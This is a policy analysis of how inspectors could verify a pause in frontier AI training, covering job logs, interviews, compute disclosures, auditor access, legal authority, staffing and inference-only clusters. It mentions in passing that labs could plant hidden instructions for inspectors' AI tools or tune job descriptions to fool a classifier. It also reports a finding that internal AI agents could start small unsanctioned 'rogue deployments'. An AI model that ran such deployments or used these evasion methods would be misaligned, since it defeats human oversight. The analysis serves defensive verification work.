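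A lab that knows the inspectors read the largest jobs first will be tempted to split a large job into small ones. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) describes a way for cloud providers to detect this tactic. Inspectors inside the lab should be able to detect it more easily than a cloud provider, because they can read the code and see which jobs load weights saved by an earlier job. They could then combine the related jobs and rank them as one.

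These percentages assume that the records are complete and that inspectors recognize every violation they read. If they recognize only half, the 95% chance in the first example drops to 78%. If the job isn't in the log, the chance is zero however many entries they read.

### Interviews, walk-throughs and escalation

Logs are better evidence of what ran than of why. An inspector who finds a 40,000-hour job labeled "data quality" can ask the engineer who started it what it was for, then ask a colleague the same question. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how outsiders could check AI companies' safety and security claims, also says that auditors might need interviews to verify information and to learn about poorly documented topics.

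The inspectors should choose whom they interview, and managers should stay out of the room. Questions about ordinary details may be the most useful, such as who was on call last weekend, what crashed, and who fixed it. If a lab has falsified its logs to hide a training run, coaching forty engineers to give matching answers about those details would be much harder than coaching executives to deny the run.

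Inspectors make unannounced walk-throughs to check the lab's records against its hardware. An inspector picks a rack, reads the serial numbers and asks a technician which job the rack is running. If the log lists the rack as idle but its fans are running hard, the lab has to explain the discrepancy. Inspectors who live nearby can do this at three in the morning, without a visa application or flight booking that would warn the lab.

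Most anomalies will be mistakes, so inspectors should first ask the person responsible a quick question and give them perhaps a day to answer. If the answer doesn't fit the records, the inspectors can ask for the underlying files, interview people separately and have the lab preserve its logs. Unresolved cases go to the inspectorate, the body that employs the inspectors and is accountable for their findings.

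The deadlines matter because inspectors can't stop a job themselves. In the earlier example, 3,000 unexplained chips could perform another 7 × 10²³ operations each week a dispute lasted. Brundage and colleagues recommended quick, independent mediation of disputes over access. They also wanted auditors to count a refusal of access against a company unless it had a good reason. Otherwise a lab with something to hide could benefit from refusing.

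### Disclosing where the compute goes

Accounts of how a lab uses its compute are useful for much more than enforcing a ban on large training runs. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI R&D, safety research, customers and other purposes, and that outside auditors check the reports. Lifland called these reports verified compute allocation disclosures and argued that nearly every restriction short of switching off the chips depends on them.

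The auditor has to establish that the lab used its known compute as reported and that it has no hidden compute. A lab could defeat almost any restriction by deceiving the auditor about either point. For example, if agents must run under supervision, the lab could run them unsupervised on chips the auditor doesn't know about.

Lifland's most detailed example is a waiting period before a company may use a new model internally. The auditor must confirm that no internal jobs run the restricted model, which requires a reliable way to tell internal jobs from customer traffic. The company must also not use its own public service for AI research and bring the results back inside, or get the same help from another company's model.

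A simple delay to training runs might need less bookkeeping, but Lifland thought it would be much less effective because researchers would keep improving their methods. China might steal those improvements during the delay, and the lab could apply them all at once when it ended.

In the log that Larsen and Dean proposed, each entry for a research job would list any AI agent that started the job and any other jobs or agents that the job started. An inspector could follow those links from a harmless-looking script to the experiments it launched. Entries for customer traffic would show how much text was processed and whether the results feed into training.

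The log would have one large gap, because some customers have agreements under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. For this traffic, the log would show how much text passed through but not what it was about. An outside firm doing AI research for the lab would therefore have good reason to ask for such an agreement. Inspectors could still examine contracts, payments and any data that came back.

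The company would then classify its jobs using both AI tools and human reviewers, and might publish the totals every two weeks. Larsen and Dean wanted each report to include an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor had failed to resolve. They also wanted companies to publish the reports in a form that carries penalties for false statements, such as financial disclosures. The risk of penalties would give chief executives and boards a reason to investigate their own staff, although Larsen and Dean acknowledged that executives might still lie or might not know about a conspiracy below them.

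Whole-lab inspection makes disclosures of this kind easier to check. An auditor who visits occasionally has to take much of the database on trust, but resident inspectors can watch entries arrive and compare them with the machines.

### Letting AI systems read the logs

If AI tools do most of the first reading, as Choussat and Khoja proposed, the human inspectors' workload depends heavily on the tools' error rate.

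Suppose a month's records contain a million items, ten of which are evidence of violations. A tool that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent items would give inspectors nine real cases and about 1,000 false alarms. At 15 minutes each, that is roughly 250 hours of reading, which a small team could manage. If the tool wrongly flagged 1% instead, the reading would take about 2,500 hours, and tired inspectors would start dismissing flags without much thought.

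Missed violations are a bigger worry because they may not be random. If a model misclassifies one disguised job, it will probably misclassify others disguised the same way, and running it again won't help much. A lab with a copy of the inspectors' tool could also rewrite the description of a forbidden job until the tool accepted it, then put only that version in the log. And since the lab writes most of the text the tool reads, it could hide instructions to the tool in a code comment or an error message.

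Keeping the tool secret would make rehearsal harder. But then the lab, and its government if the pause were international, would have to accept findings from software they couldn't examine. They might reasonably suspect that the tool was copying the lab's secrets or exaggerating its violations.

Inspectors could reduce these errors by using models from different developers and by having people read a random sample of what the tools did not flag. They could also add invented violations to a copy of the log and count how many the tools find. This would measure the tools' miss rate, but only for tricks the inspectors had thought of.

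Inspectors have another reason not to rely on the lab's own agents. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but not the means to make them very hard to shut down. Even at an honest company, a rogue deployment might appear in an inspector's accounts as accelerator-hours that no employee could explain. An agent built on the same model as the rogue agents would be a poor choice to look for them.

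### The access that evaluators have now

METR's work in 2026 gives some idea of what outsiders can learn from inside a lab and how easily a company can limit it.

For the Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text a model produces while working through a problem). The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally. They had no right to approve the final report, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements.

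But any of the four companies could have left the pilot partway through without the public hearing about it, and METR wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". METR also said that needing good relationships with the companies affected its decisions, including how hard it pushed back on redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. These terms may have been reasonable for getting access to four competing companies, but an inspectorate could not verify a pause on the same terms, because a lab about to be caught breaking the pause would be the most likely to leave quietly.

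METR got deeper access to Anthropic later in the year. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, said the company had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says six people received company hardware, a workspace and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic could not veto publication of their risk analysis.

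METR was by then well into a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the results, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the study took about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks and included around 15 interviews. That was enough for METR to reach its own conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had read a private version of the risk report and a lot of other internal data.

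The public can't check that reasoning very well. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. This need not be a problem for a pause, because inspectors could report to governments without publishing their evidence. Those governments would still need to see enough of it to judge whether the inspectors were right.

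METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. This is a more serious limitation for anyone verifying a pause, because a pause depends on this kind of check. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but an inspection isn't useful if the company being inspected can cancel it.

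Brundage and colleagues compare such arrangements using four AI Assurance Levels, which range from a limited audit of one system to an investigation that could catch a determined, well-funded cheat. They estimated the costs only roughly.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What could still go unnoticed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely the company's own information about a particular system | Problems elsewhere in the company, and false information from it | $300,000–$600,000 for several weeks to a few months |
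| 2 | Direct evidence gathered over months, with some continuous monitoring | Undisclosed training runs, hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more for several months |
| 3 | Full access and continuous monitoring over several years | Tampering with the monitoring systems, or collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Verification strong enough to withstand a highly resourced cheat | Entirely new evasion methods and compromised hardware suppliers | Several million dollars a year |

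In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice at level 1 and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. METR's work at Anthropic had some features of level 2, including its eleven-week length and direct access to internal data.

Brundage and colleagues' example of a level 3 finding is that no undisclosed training run had exceeded an agreed threshold. An inspector verifying a pause would have to report something close to this. They judged level 3 "(at least) very difficult today" and level 4 infeasible, though they thought that cooperation between the United States and China might ultimately need level 4.

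This is hard to reconcile with Choussat and Khoja's claim that human inspectors could robustly verify a slowdown without any new technology. Part of the disagreement is about scope. Brundage and colleagues wanted auditors to cover everything from cyberattacks to users' emotional dependence on AI, while a pause inspector has a narrower job. A government could also order a lab to open its records, which would remove some of the organizational obstacles private auditors face.

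However, Brundage and colleagues called compute accounting technically challenging, and government orders wouldn't make it easy. They also expected level 3 to involve several years of monitoring, which newly arrived inspectors couldn't have done. For a domestic pause of a few months, something between levels 2 and 3 may be good enough, since it could expose a large training run and a company would risk prosecution for hiding one. The warning from Brundage and colleagues matters more for Choussat and Khoja's stronger claim, which concerns a rival state that may be helping its labs cheat. Money is unlikely to be an obstacle in either case, because a frontier lab or a government can easily afford a few million dollars a year.

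### What employees may tell an inspector

Inspectors may first hear about a hidden project from someone who works on it. Brundage and colleagues recommended protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers to help discover whether a company is withholding information. But employees also handle secrets unrelated to a pause, so they need to know which information they may discuss.

A lab and its employees may disagree about what employees can share with inspectors. For example, a safety researcher might tell an inspector that a computing job has a misleading label, and hand over a document that also describes an unreleased training method.

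A lab might say it fired a researcher for mishandling confidential information, while the researcher says the real reason was talking to an inspector. Outsiders would rarely have the evidence to tell which account is true.

Whether the lab or the researcher is right may not matter much to a colleague deciding whether to talk to an inspector, because the safest choice in both cases is to say less. If the lab is right, people can lose their jobs for mishandling information even when they are reporting a possible violation. If the researcher is right, the lab can use its confidentiality rules to punish people for talking.

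A pause agreement would therefore need written rules before the first interview. They should list subjects that staff may always discuss with inspectors, such as where chips are located, what a computing job is for, and any instruction to mislabel a job. Staff should be able to raise these subjects without asking a manager first or telling one afterward. The rules should also specify how to hand over a document, because without a set procedure, it is easy to start a dispute about how a disclosure was made. Conversations with inspectors from a rival state would need tighter limits, since an employee who revealed a trade secret to one might be committing a crime.

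Someone outside the lab would have to settle disputes over what counts as sensitive, because the lab's own lawyers could classify even the existence of a secret training run as sensitive. The lab should still be able to dismiss an employee who sells its code, but before dismissing anyone who has spoken to inspectors, it should have to show an independent reviewer that the reason is unrelated to those conversations.

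Routine interviews would give whistleblowers some further protection. If inspectors spoke privately with forty employees every month, and chose most of them at random, the lab would have trouble working out which one had told them about a hidden computing job.

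## Setting up an inspectorate, and how long it takes

Choussat and Khoja wrote in AI Frontiers that giving inspectors a full view of a lab would probably be as simple as granting read-only permissions. An administrator could do that in an afternoon. But inspections cannot start until someone has the legal right to demand those permissions, and someone else has hired inspectors who understand what they are reading and agreed with the lab on what happens if it refuses.

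### The December 2026 promise to hire auditors

On December 3, 2026, the White House's AI task force met six companies: SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. They all agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by December 31, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish.

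The deadline adds a date to an accord that the same companies signed with President Trump on September 29. Under the accord, each company monitors what its models can do and tries to stop them from hacking other systems. The outside auditor assesses whether those controls work, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The White House announced no way to enforce the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The signatories said it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, as quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

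Neither the accord nor the December statement sets a minimum level of access for the auditors. The companies hire the auditors, so presumably they also pay them, and no published rule stops a company from choosing a more agreeable auditor next year. Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were still no standards for evaluators' access and no settled system for funding them.

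A company could therefore keep its promise in very different ways. Amodei's pledge of September 12 was generous. It would give evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish key findings, including what access Anthropic had refused them (Ough, 2026, *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors and presented them as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

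One of the four is Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". The team may tell the public what those rules are, which is more than the accord requires.

All of this falls far short of whole-lab inspection. The accord doesn't restrict training, so a company could pass its audit during its largest training run ever. The auditors have no right to enter a building against the company's wishes and no duty to report to a government. They also have no right to inspect data centers that a lab rents. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest companies renting out data centers, haven't signed the accord.

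The dates from the autumn are still the best available evidence of how quickly a willing lab can let outsiders in. METR's team began work at Anthropic 33 days after Amodei's pledge, and OpenAI signed its agreements 65 days after Altman's. The accord's deadline for hiring an auditor falls 93 days after the signing. One to three months therefore seems realistic for negotiating access and issuing laptops and badges, at least when there is no emergency.

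Anthropic's 33 days may understate how long setup usually takes, because Anthropic had already worked with METR on several reviews over the previous year. Even 33 days would have been too long for some of the pauses labs have declared. OpenAI's halt in September lasted eleven days, so inspectors on METR's schedule would have arrived after it ended.

### Making a lab open the door

A lab that consents can admit inspectors under an ordinary contract. The federal government could also make inspection a condition of buying a company's models. Neither that condition nor a subpoena for documents requires a new law.

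Inspectors need legal authority to stay for months against a company's wishes. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace-safety inspectors generally need a warrant when an owner refuses them entry. Courts have made exceptions for a few closely regulated trades, such as gun dealing, but AI development has no comparable history of regulation. An agency can often get an inspection warrant quickly, but it first needs a statute that authorizes the inspection.

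The closest existing statute is probably the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that Congress has to renew periodically. It lets the president inspect companies' records and premises when necessary to administer it. In a 2023 order, President Biden used the act to require reports on large training runs, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president who needed inspectors quickly might stretch the act to cover them. But the act is mainly meant to secure supplies for national defense, and a lab told to stop its most valuable work would have a strong incentive to sue.

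Congress would almost certainly have to act for the government to do the following:

- order a halt that binds companies that haven't agreed to one;
- give inspectors a standing right to enter labs and data centers, copy records and question staff;
- punish a refusal with more than bad publicity;
- fund a permanent inspectorate.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, and legislators could borrow much of the wording of its rules. These require the plant's owner to give the inspectors office space and the same immediate access as regular plant employees. That is close to what Amodei offered, except that a plant owner can't withdraw it.

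Passing a bill could take weeks or years. Congress can grant sweeping powers quickly after a shock, as it did when it enacted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Without a shock, a bill's prospects are poor. Duball described Congress as at an impasse over AI in September 2026, with Trump opposed to legislation.

A statute would also remove a legal danger for companies that want to pause voluntarily. Felstead (2026) explained in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that under American antitrust law, courts weigh the benefits of most deals between competitors against their harms. But agreements to restrict output are illegal regardless of their benefits, and a joint promise to stop developing products looks a lot like such an agreement. The features that make a pause credible, such as verification and penalties for defecting, also help a plaintiff prove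 that the companies had an agreement.

Felstead thought it would be easier to defend a scheme in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor. Some legal risk would remain, because one lab's failed test would still hold back its rivals' products. If a law ordered the labs to stop, obeying it plainly wouldn't be a conspiracy.

Whatever their legal basis, inspections need a rule, written in advance, for when a lab refuses to admit an inspector. A workable rule might give the lab two hours to let the inspector in, then require it to idle the disputed chips until it does. Drafting the rule takes a day or two, but getting companies to accept it could take months, because idle chips are expensive and inspectors will sometimes be wrong.

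### Finding an employer and staff

The obvious federal employer for the inspectors is the Commerce Department's AI center, now called CAISSI (the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence) and formerly CAISI. Naming it as the inspectorate could take only days, but it would start from a weak position. IFP, a Washington think tank, has urged Congress to give the center at least $84 million a year for the kind of work it already does. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about their independence.

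That concern would be much more serious for an inspectorate. An official who can close a company's training clusters could be told to go easy on the president's friends, or to find violations at a company that has annoyed him. Trump was also considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), but a board that size could supervise inspectors, not do the inspections itself. A new agency whose leaders serve fixed terms would be better protected from political pressure, but would probably take a year or more to set up.

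Private evaluators could begin sooner because some already have access badges, and a government could borrow their staff while it recruits its own. Choosing an evaluator with no stake in the company is hard. Anthropic's conditions for independence include holding no equity in the company, which rules out many former lab employees unless they sell their shares. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, makes money by helping businesses adopt AI.

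Vetting adds more delay, because a US top-secret clearance often takes more than half a year. People who already hold one can start at once, and the national laboratories and intelligence agencies employ many such people. Most domestic inspections need only a locked room and company laptops as a workspace, which take days to arrange. A room approved for classified material can take many months.

Inspectors then have to learn the job. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build embedded evaluation. They probably wouldn't plan to spend that much if enough trained people were already available.

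### Two nuclear precedents

International inspection also needs a foreign government's consent. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, is an encouraging precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, looks like a discouraging one.

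| | INF Treaty | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Political groundwork | Talks opened in November 1981, broke off in 1983 and resumed in 1985 | Agency founded in July 1957; Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970 |
| Inspection terms | Signed with the treaty on December 8, 1987 | Standard agreement approved in April 1971 |
| First inspections | July 1, 1988, 30 days after the treaty took effect | Individual reactors in the early 1960s; first standard agreement took effect in February 1972 |
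| Inspectors | Each side could list up to 200 for visits and 200 for factory gates | A few hundred today |
| Number of inspections | More than 100 Soviet sites in the first 60 days, then up to 20 short-notice visits a year, falling to 10 | Roughly 3,000 inspections and other field checks a year |

The INF figure of 30 days leaves out most of the preparation. The United States created an On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, staffed it largely with people borrowed from the armed forces, and rehearsed inspections on US bases. The first inspection came almost seven months after the treaty was signed. Talks had begun more than six and a half years before that inspection, but the two sides spent most of that time disputing which missiles to ban and whether to ban any. They worked out most of the inspection terms in 1987, once the Soviet Union had accepted intrusive visits.

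Inspectors could start quickly because their job was mostly counting. Each side had given the other a list of its sites, with the number of missiles and launchers at each. If the list gave 36 missiles for a base and the inspectors found 37, they could identify the discrepancy without knowing what the extra missile was for.

Verification was harder at the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, which still made a permitted long-range missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. The treaty therefore let the Americans keep up to 30 people at the factory gate around the clock. They also had the right to look inside missile canisters with an imaging machine, but it didn't come into use until 1990. Its introduction led to a dispute in which the Soviets took missiles out of the plant unscanned. Inspectors had begun counting missiles within weeks, but it took almost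 two more years to arrange a way to tell the two similar missiles apart.

Inspecting an AI lab would involve both kinds of work. Inspectors can count buildings, racks and chips at declared sites much as earlier inspectors counted missiles, and could begin within weeks of an agreement. Determining whether those chips are training a model or serving customers is closer to the problem at Votkinsk, but harder in one respect, because a chip can switch between the two in minutes.

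The IAEA inspected individual reactors under separate agreements for years before it had a standard one. Governments had not committed to opening all their nuclear material to inspection, and did so only with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A committee then drafted the standard agreement in under a year. The long wait is therefore evidence that the politics were hard, but a poor guide to how long the drafting takes.

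The history of nuclear inspections suggests that inspections of AI labs could be slow to set up. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, each country had to conclude its own agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. The treaty gave its original members about two years from its entry into force to do so, and many missed the deadline. A pause between the United States and China would involve only two governments, but they would have to settle many of the same details, such as visas, legal immunity, interpreters, and what inspectors may write down and take home. They would also need rules for managed access, which lets inspectors check what they need to without seeing unrelated secrets.

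In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues, a group that includes Chinese scholars, drew on past cooperation to consider how the two countries might check each other's AI commitments. They concluded that practical arrangements acceptable to both sides would need further research, testing and talks with officials and industry. Choussat and Khoja were less cautious, arguing that inspectors who could count warheads "can certainly check worklogs".

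### How many inspectors?

Suppose an agreement covers ten labs and thirty data centers, with inspectors present around the clock. An inspector who works 40 hours a week for 44 weeks a year, allowing for holidays, illness and training, covers 1,760 hours. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one post filled all year takes about five inspectors (8,760 ÷ 1,760 = 4.98).

With two people on each shift, one could walk the floor while the other watches the meters, and either would be harder to bribe or threaten. Labs would also need specialists on weekdays who can read training code, trace jobs and interview researchers. Twelve people per lab is a guess, but it is twice the size of METR's team at Anthropic, which didn't have to account for every chip.

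| Work | Calculation | People |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers, two inspectors at all hours | 30 × 2 × 5 | 300 |
| Labs, two inspectors at all hours | 10 × 2 × 5 | 100 |
| Labs, weekday specialists | 10 × 12 | 120 |
| Lawyers, analysts, security and managers | 25% of 520 | 130 |
| Total | | 650 |

At $400,000 a person, including overhead, this would cost $260 million a year. That is about three times the budget IFP wanted for CAISI, but small compared with what the labs spend on chips.

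The total depends mostly on how closely inspectors watch the data centers. If thirty people in roving teams made unannounced visits and relied on cameras in between, the same regime would need about 310 people. If every data center had as many inspectors as the INF Treaty allowed at a factory gate, it would need 1,400. An international regime would also need escorts from the host country, as the INF inspections did.

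Most of the 400 people on round-the-clock duty could be data center technicians and electrical engineers rather than AI researchers. They could learn to check serial numbers, cables and power readings in a few weeks. The bottleneck would be hiring the 120 specialists. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each, so an inspectorate would need ten times as many specialists as those two teams combined. Most people with the right skills work for the companies they would be inspecting, at salaries a government would struggle to match.

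### Ready for what?

Choussat and Khoja are right that inspectors can read logs, count chips and question staff without any new technology. The AI Futures Project similarly wrote that the US government could require a domestic slowdown now with "little setup time". It also suggested that whistleblower protections and interviews might be enough to verify how companies divide their compute, provided the penalties for cheating were harsh.

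That is plausible for a simple rule backed by American courts. A government that acted after a shock could probably have small teams reading job logs at willing labs within a month. If it needed a new law to enter unwilling labs, two to four months would be fast. An inspectorate of 650 people would take one to two years to hire and train, and would make mistakes while it learned.

An agreement with China would take longer. If both governments had already decided to pause, they might agree on declared sites and basic chip counts in several months, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with missiles in 1987. Agreeing on access to code, messages and staff would probably take at least another year, since neither government has ever given a rival similar access. These are rough estimates, and a bad enough scare could shorten them. Even so, politicians who announced an international pause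 tomorrow would have to rely on each other's word for months. Technical verification would also take time.

Preserving evidence makes some of the delay in setting up an inspectorate less harmful. On the first day of a pause, a government could order labs to keep every job log and copy new entries to storage they can't alter. Inspectors who arrived six weeks later could then use the logs to check what the labs had run before they arrived, though they couldn't rule out entries that were false from the start.

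Governments and labs could do most of the other preparation before anyone agrees to a pause. The auditors that companies hire in December could practice the central task by accounting for one month of a lab's accelerator-hours, under a contract that the company can't cancel halfway through. The same contracts could give the auditors wider access automatically if the government orders a halt. Congress could draft a bill with antitrust protection and a rule for refusals.

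A government could also keep a reserve of inspectors who have clearances, own no shares in the labs and train together for a few weeks a year. Sixty specialists would cover five American labs at the staffing assumed above, and they could keep their ordinary jobs until called up.

A rehearsal would be the most useful preparation for an international pause. American and Chinese teams could each inspect a small cluster of older chips in the other's country. The clusters would run jobs that contain no secrets, with a few violations planted for the inspectors to find. The teams would learn which visa, translation and evidence rules don't work before a real pause depended on them.

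## Inference-only clusters: how they work and how long they take to build

Inference-only clusters are converted data centers that can run finished models but not usefully train new ones. Verifying them depends on wiring and monitoring equipment instead of job logs, so inspectors need to know much less about each job. But someone has to design, build and install that equipment, and in 2026 most of it existed only as designs or prototypes.

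### Why training and inference leave different traces

A large training run uses many copies of the same model. Each copy has its own group of chips and works through different data. After every batch, a copy calculates a gradient, a list of numbers, one per weight, used to adjust the weights. Every few seconds, for weeks, all the copies have to combine their gradients before any of them can start the next batch.

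When a model serves customers, each copy answers questions independently, so the copies have no results to combine.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimated that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights, needs nearly 200,000 times as much traffic as running it for customers. They worked under a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. At two bytes per number, one gradient takes up 1.34 TB, so if each training step lasts ten seconds, a copy of the model has to send and receive about 270 GB per second. A group of 72 chips running the same model for customers might produce 10,000 tokens (word fragments) per chip per second, or 1.4 MB per second for the whole group.

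Inference doesn't change a model's weights, so anyone who has the weights, the question and a record of how the chips ran the job can rerun it and should get the same answer. If a lab has secretly trained the model in the meantime, the answers will stop matching.

### Limiting the bandwidth between racks

The fast cables between server racks in a large cluster carry about 400 GB/s. Text inference needs far less. Google had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100 chips in late 2025 and processed about 480 trillion tokens a month. At 100 chips per rack, that is 30,000 racks, each handling 16 billion tokens a month, or about 6,000 per second. A token takes up three or four bytes, so the average rack needed around 20 KB/s. A limit of 100 KB/s per rack would leave some headroom and still be one four-millionth of the cables' capacity.

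That average is probably too low for a busy rack, because many of Google's chips were doing work other than serving text. By Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figures, a busy group of 72 chips would need 14 times the 100 KB/s limit. Negotiators would therefore have to choose between a strict limit that slows service for some customers and a looser one of perhaps 1 to 10 MB/s.

Either would greatly restrict ordinary training. The table shows how long one copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-R1 would take to send a single gradient.

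| Connection | Speed | Time to send 1.34 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Today's fast cables | 400 GB/s | 3 seconds |
| Ordinary copper cables at internet speeds | 100 MB/s | 4 hours |
| Limit that allows image generation | 1 MB/s | 16 days |
| Limit for text only | 100 KB/s | 5 months |

A frontier training run needs many thousands of such exchanges, one after another. Even with ordinary copper cables, 10,000 exchanges would take more than four years.

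Researchers can reduce this traffic, however, by compressing gradients, often about a hundredfold with little harm, and by letting each copy of the model train alone for longer before combining the results. These methods keep improving because companies want to train models across distant data centers. In a few years, a limit on traffic that makes training impractical today may only slow it down.

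Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested bandwidth limits on two machines joined by a standard Ethernet link, each with two Nvidia A100 chips. They trained two language models across the machines, then used the machines to answer text prompts and to generate images and short videos. Training sent a steady 2 to 3 GB/s between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 KB/s. Image generation used the most bandwidth of the permitted tasks, peaking at about 700 KB/s, so a limit of 1 MB/s separated all of the inference from all of the training.

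They also tried DiLoCo, a published method for training with little communication. Each machine trained alone for 500 steps before the two exchanged results. Total traffic fell from more than 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the exchanges still appeared as bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s, and the monitor easily detected them.

Detecting this kind of training is easier than preventing it. At a hard limit of 1 MB/s, the machines would need about 28 hours to send 100 GB. Judging by its traffic, the ordinary run probably lasted around an hour and a half, so the limit would have slowed the DiLoCo version roughly twentyfold. That is less than the hundredfold slowdown that Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggested a reasonable limit would cause.

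The experiment's setup was also very different from a real data center. It used four old chips and small models, and the monitor was a program on the operator's own machines, which Sarbakysh and Moskvin called "trivially spoofable". Such a monitor may be acceptable for a company that wants to reassure its own government, but a rival state would want a separate device on each cable, and inspectors to check that no other cable bypasses it. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, has prototyped limits of this kind for individual server trays, using network cards that have their own processors.

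Any limit also needs an exception for loading approved models, because a 1 TB model would take more than 11 days to load at 1 MB/s. Inspectors could keep approved models on a server they control and let only that server send data into the cluster at full speed.

### Fingerprinting the traffic

A bandwidth limiter only measures how much data passes through a cable. A network tap copies or fingerprints the data so that auditors can later check what it was.

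*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) judged that tapping the connections of individual chips would be very difficult, and that tapping servers, racks or network switches was more practical. The cheapest place for taps is the edge of the data center, where traffic enters and leaves the building. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* put the upfront cost there at less than 0.01% of the cost of the data center. Taps on the much faster connections inside the building would probably have to be introduced in phases.

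*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for the device at the cluster's edge. Before a model's answer leaves the building, the device overwrites any part of the data's addressing information that could carry a hidden message. It then releases the data on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between transmissions could also carry a message. Finally, it calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered even one character of the answer, and sends only the hash to the auditor.

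The operator has to keep the original data. Months later, the auditor can pick a hash at random and demand the data behind it. If the operator can't produce matching data, it fails the check. It can't substitute a more innocent-looking record, because that record wouldn't match the hash.

The combined device is still a design. Cankaya and colleagues simulated part of it in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical line at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much. Speed probably isn't the main obstacle, because engineers have built devices that clean traffic at that speed, and stock exchanges and militaries routinely use network taps. Nobody has yet shown that the device can resist a determined state.

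A tap at the cluster's edge also doesn't reveal what the chips inside are doing. It is meant to make secret training pointless by stopping the results from leaving, which works only if auditors can tell whether the outgoing data came from an approved model.

### Recomputing a random sample

To check this, auditors rerun a random selection of the recorded work on machines they trust. The operator declares which model produced each answer, and the auditors give that model the same question and compare the new answer with the recorded one.

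Only a small sample of traffic records needs checking. If 0.1% of the records are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false record, by the same formula that applies to sampling job logs. The required sample size doesn't grow with the size of the data center. Sampling also works much better here than with job logs, because a forbidden training run that fills only one log entry would produce a very large number of traffic records that the approved model can't reproduce.

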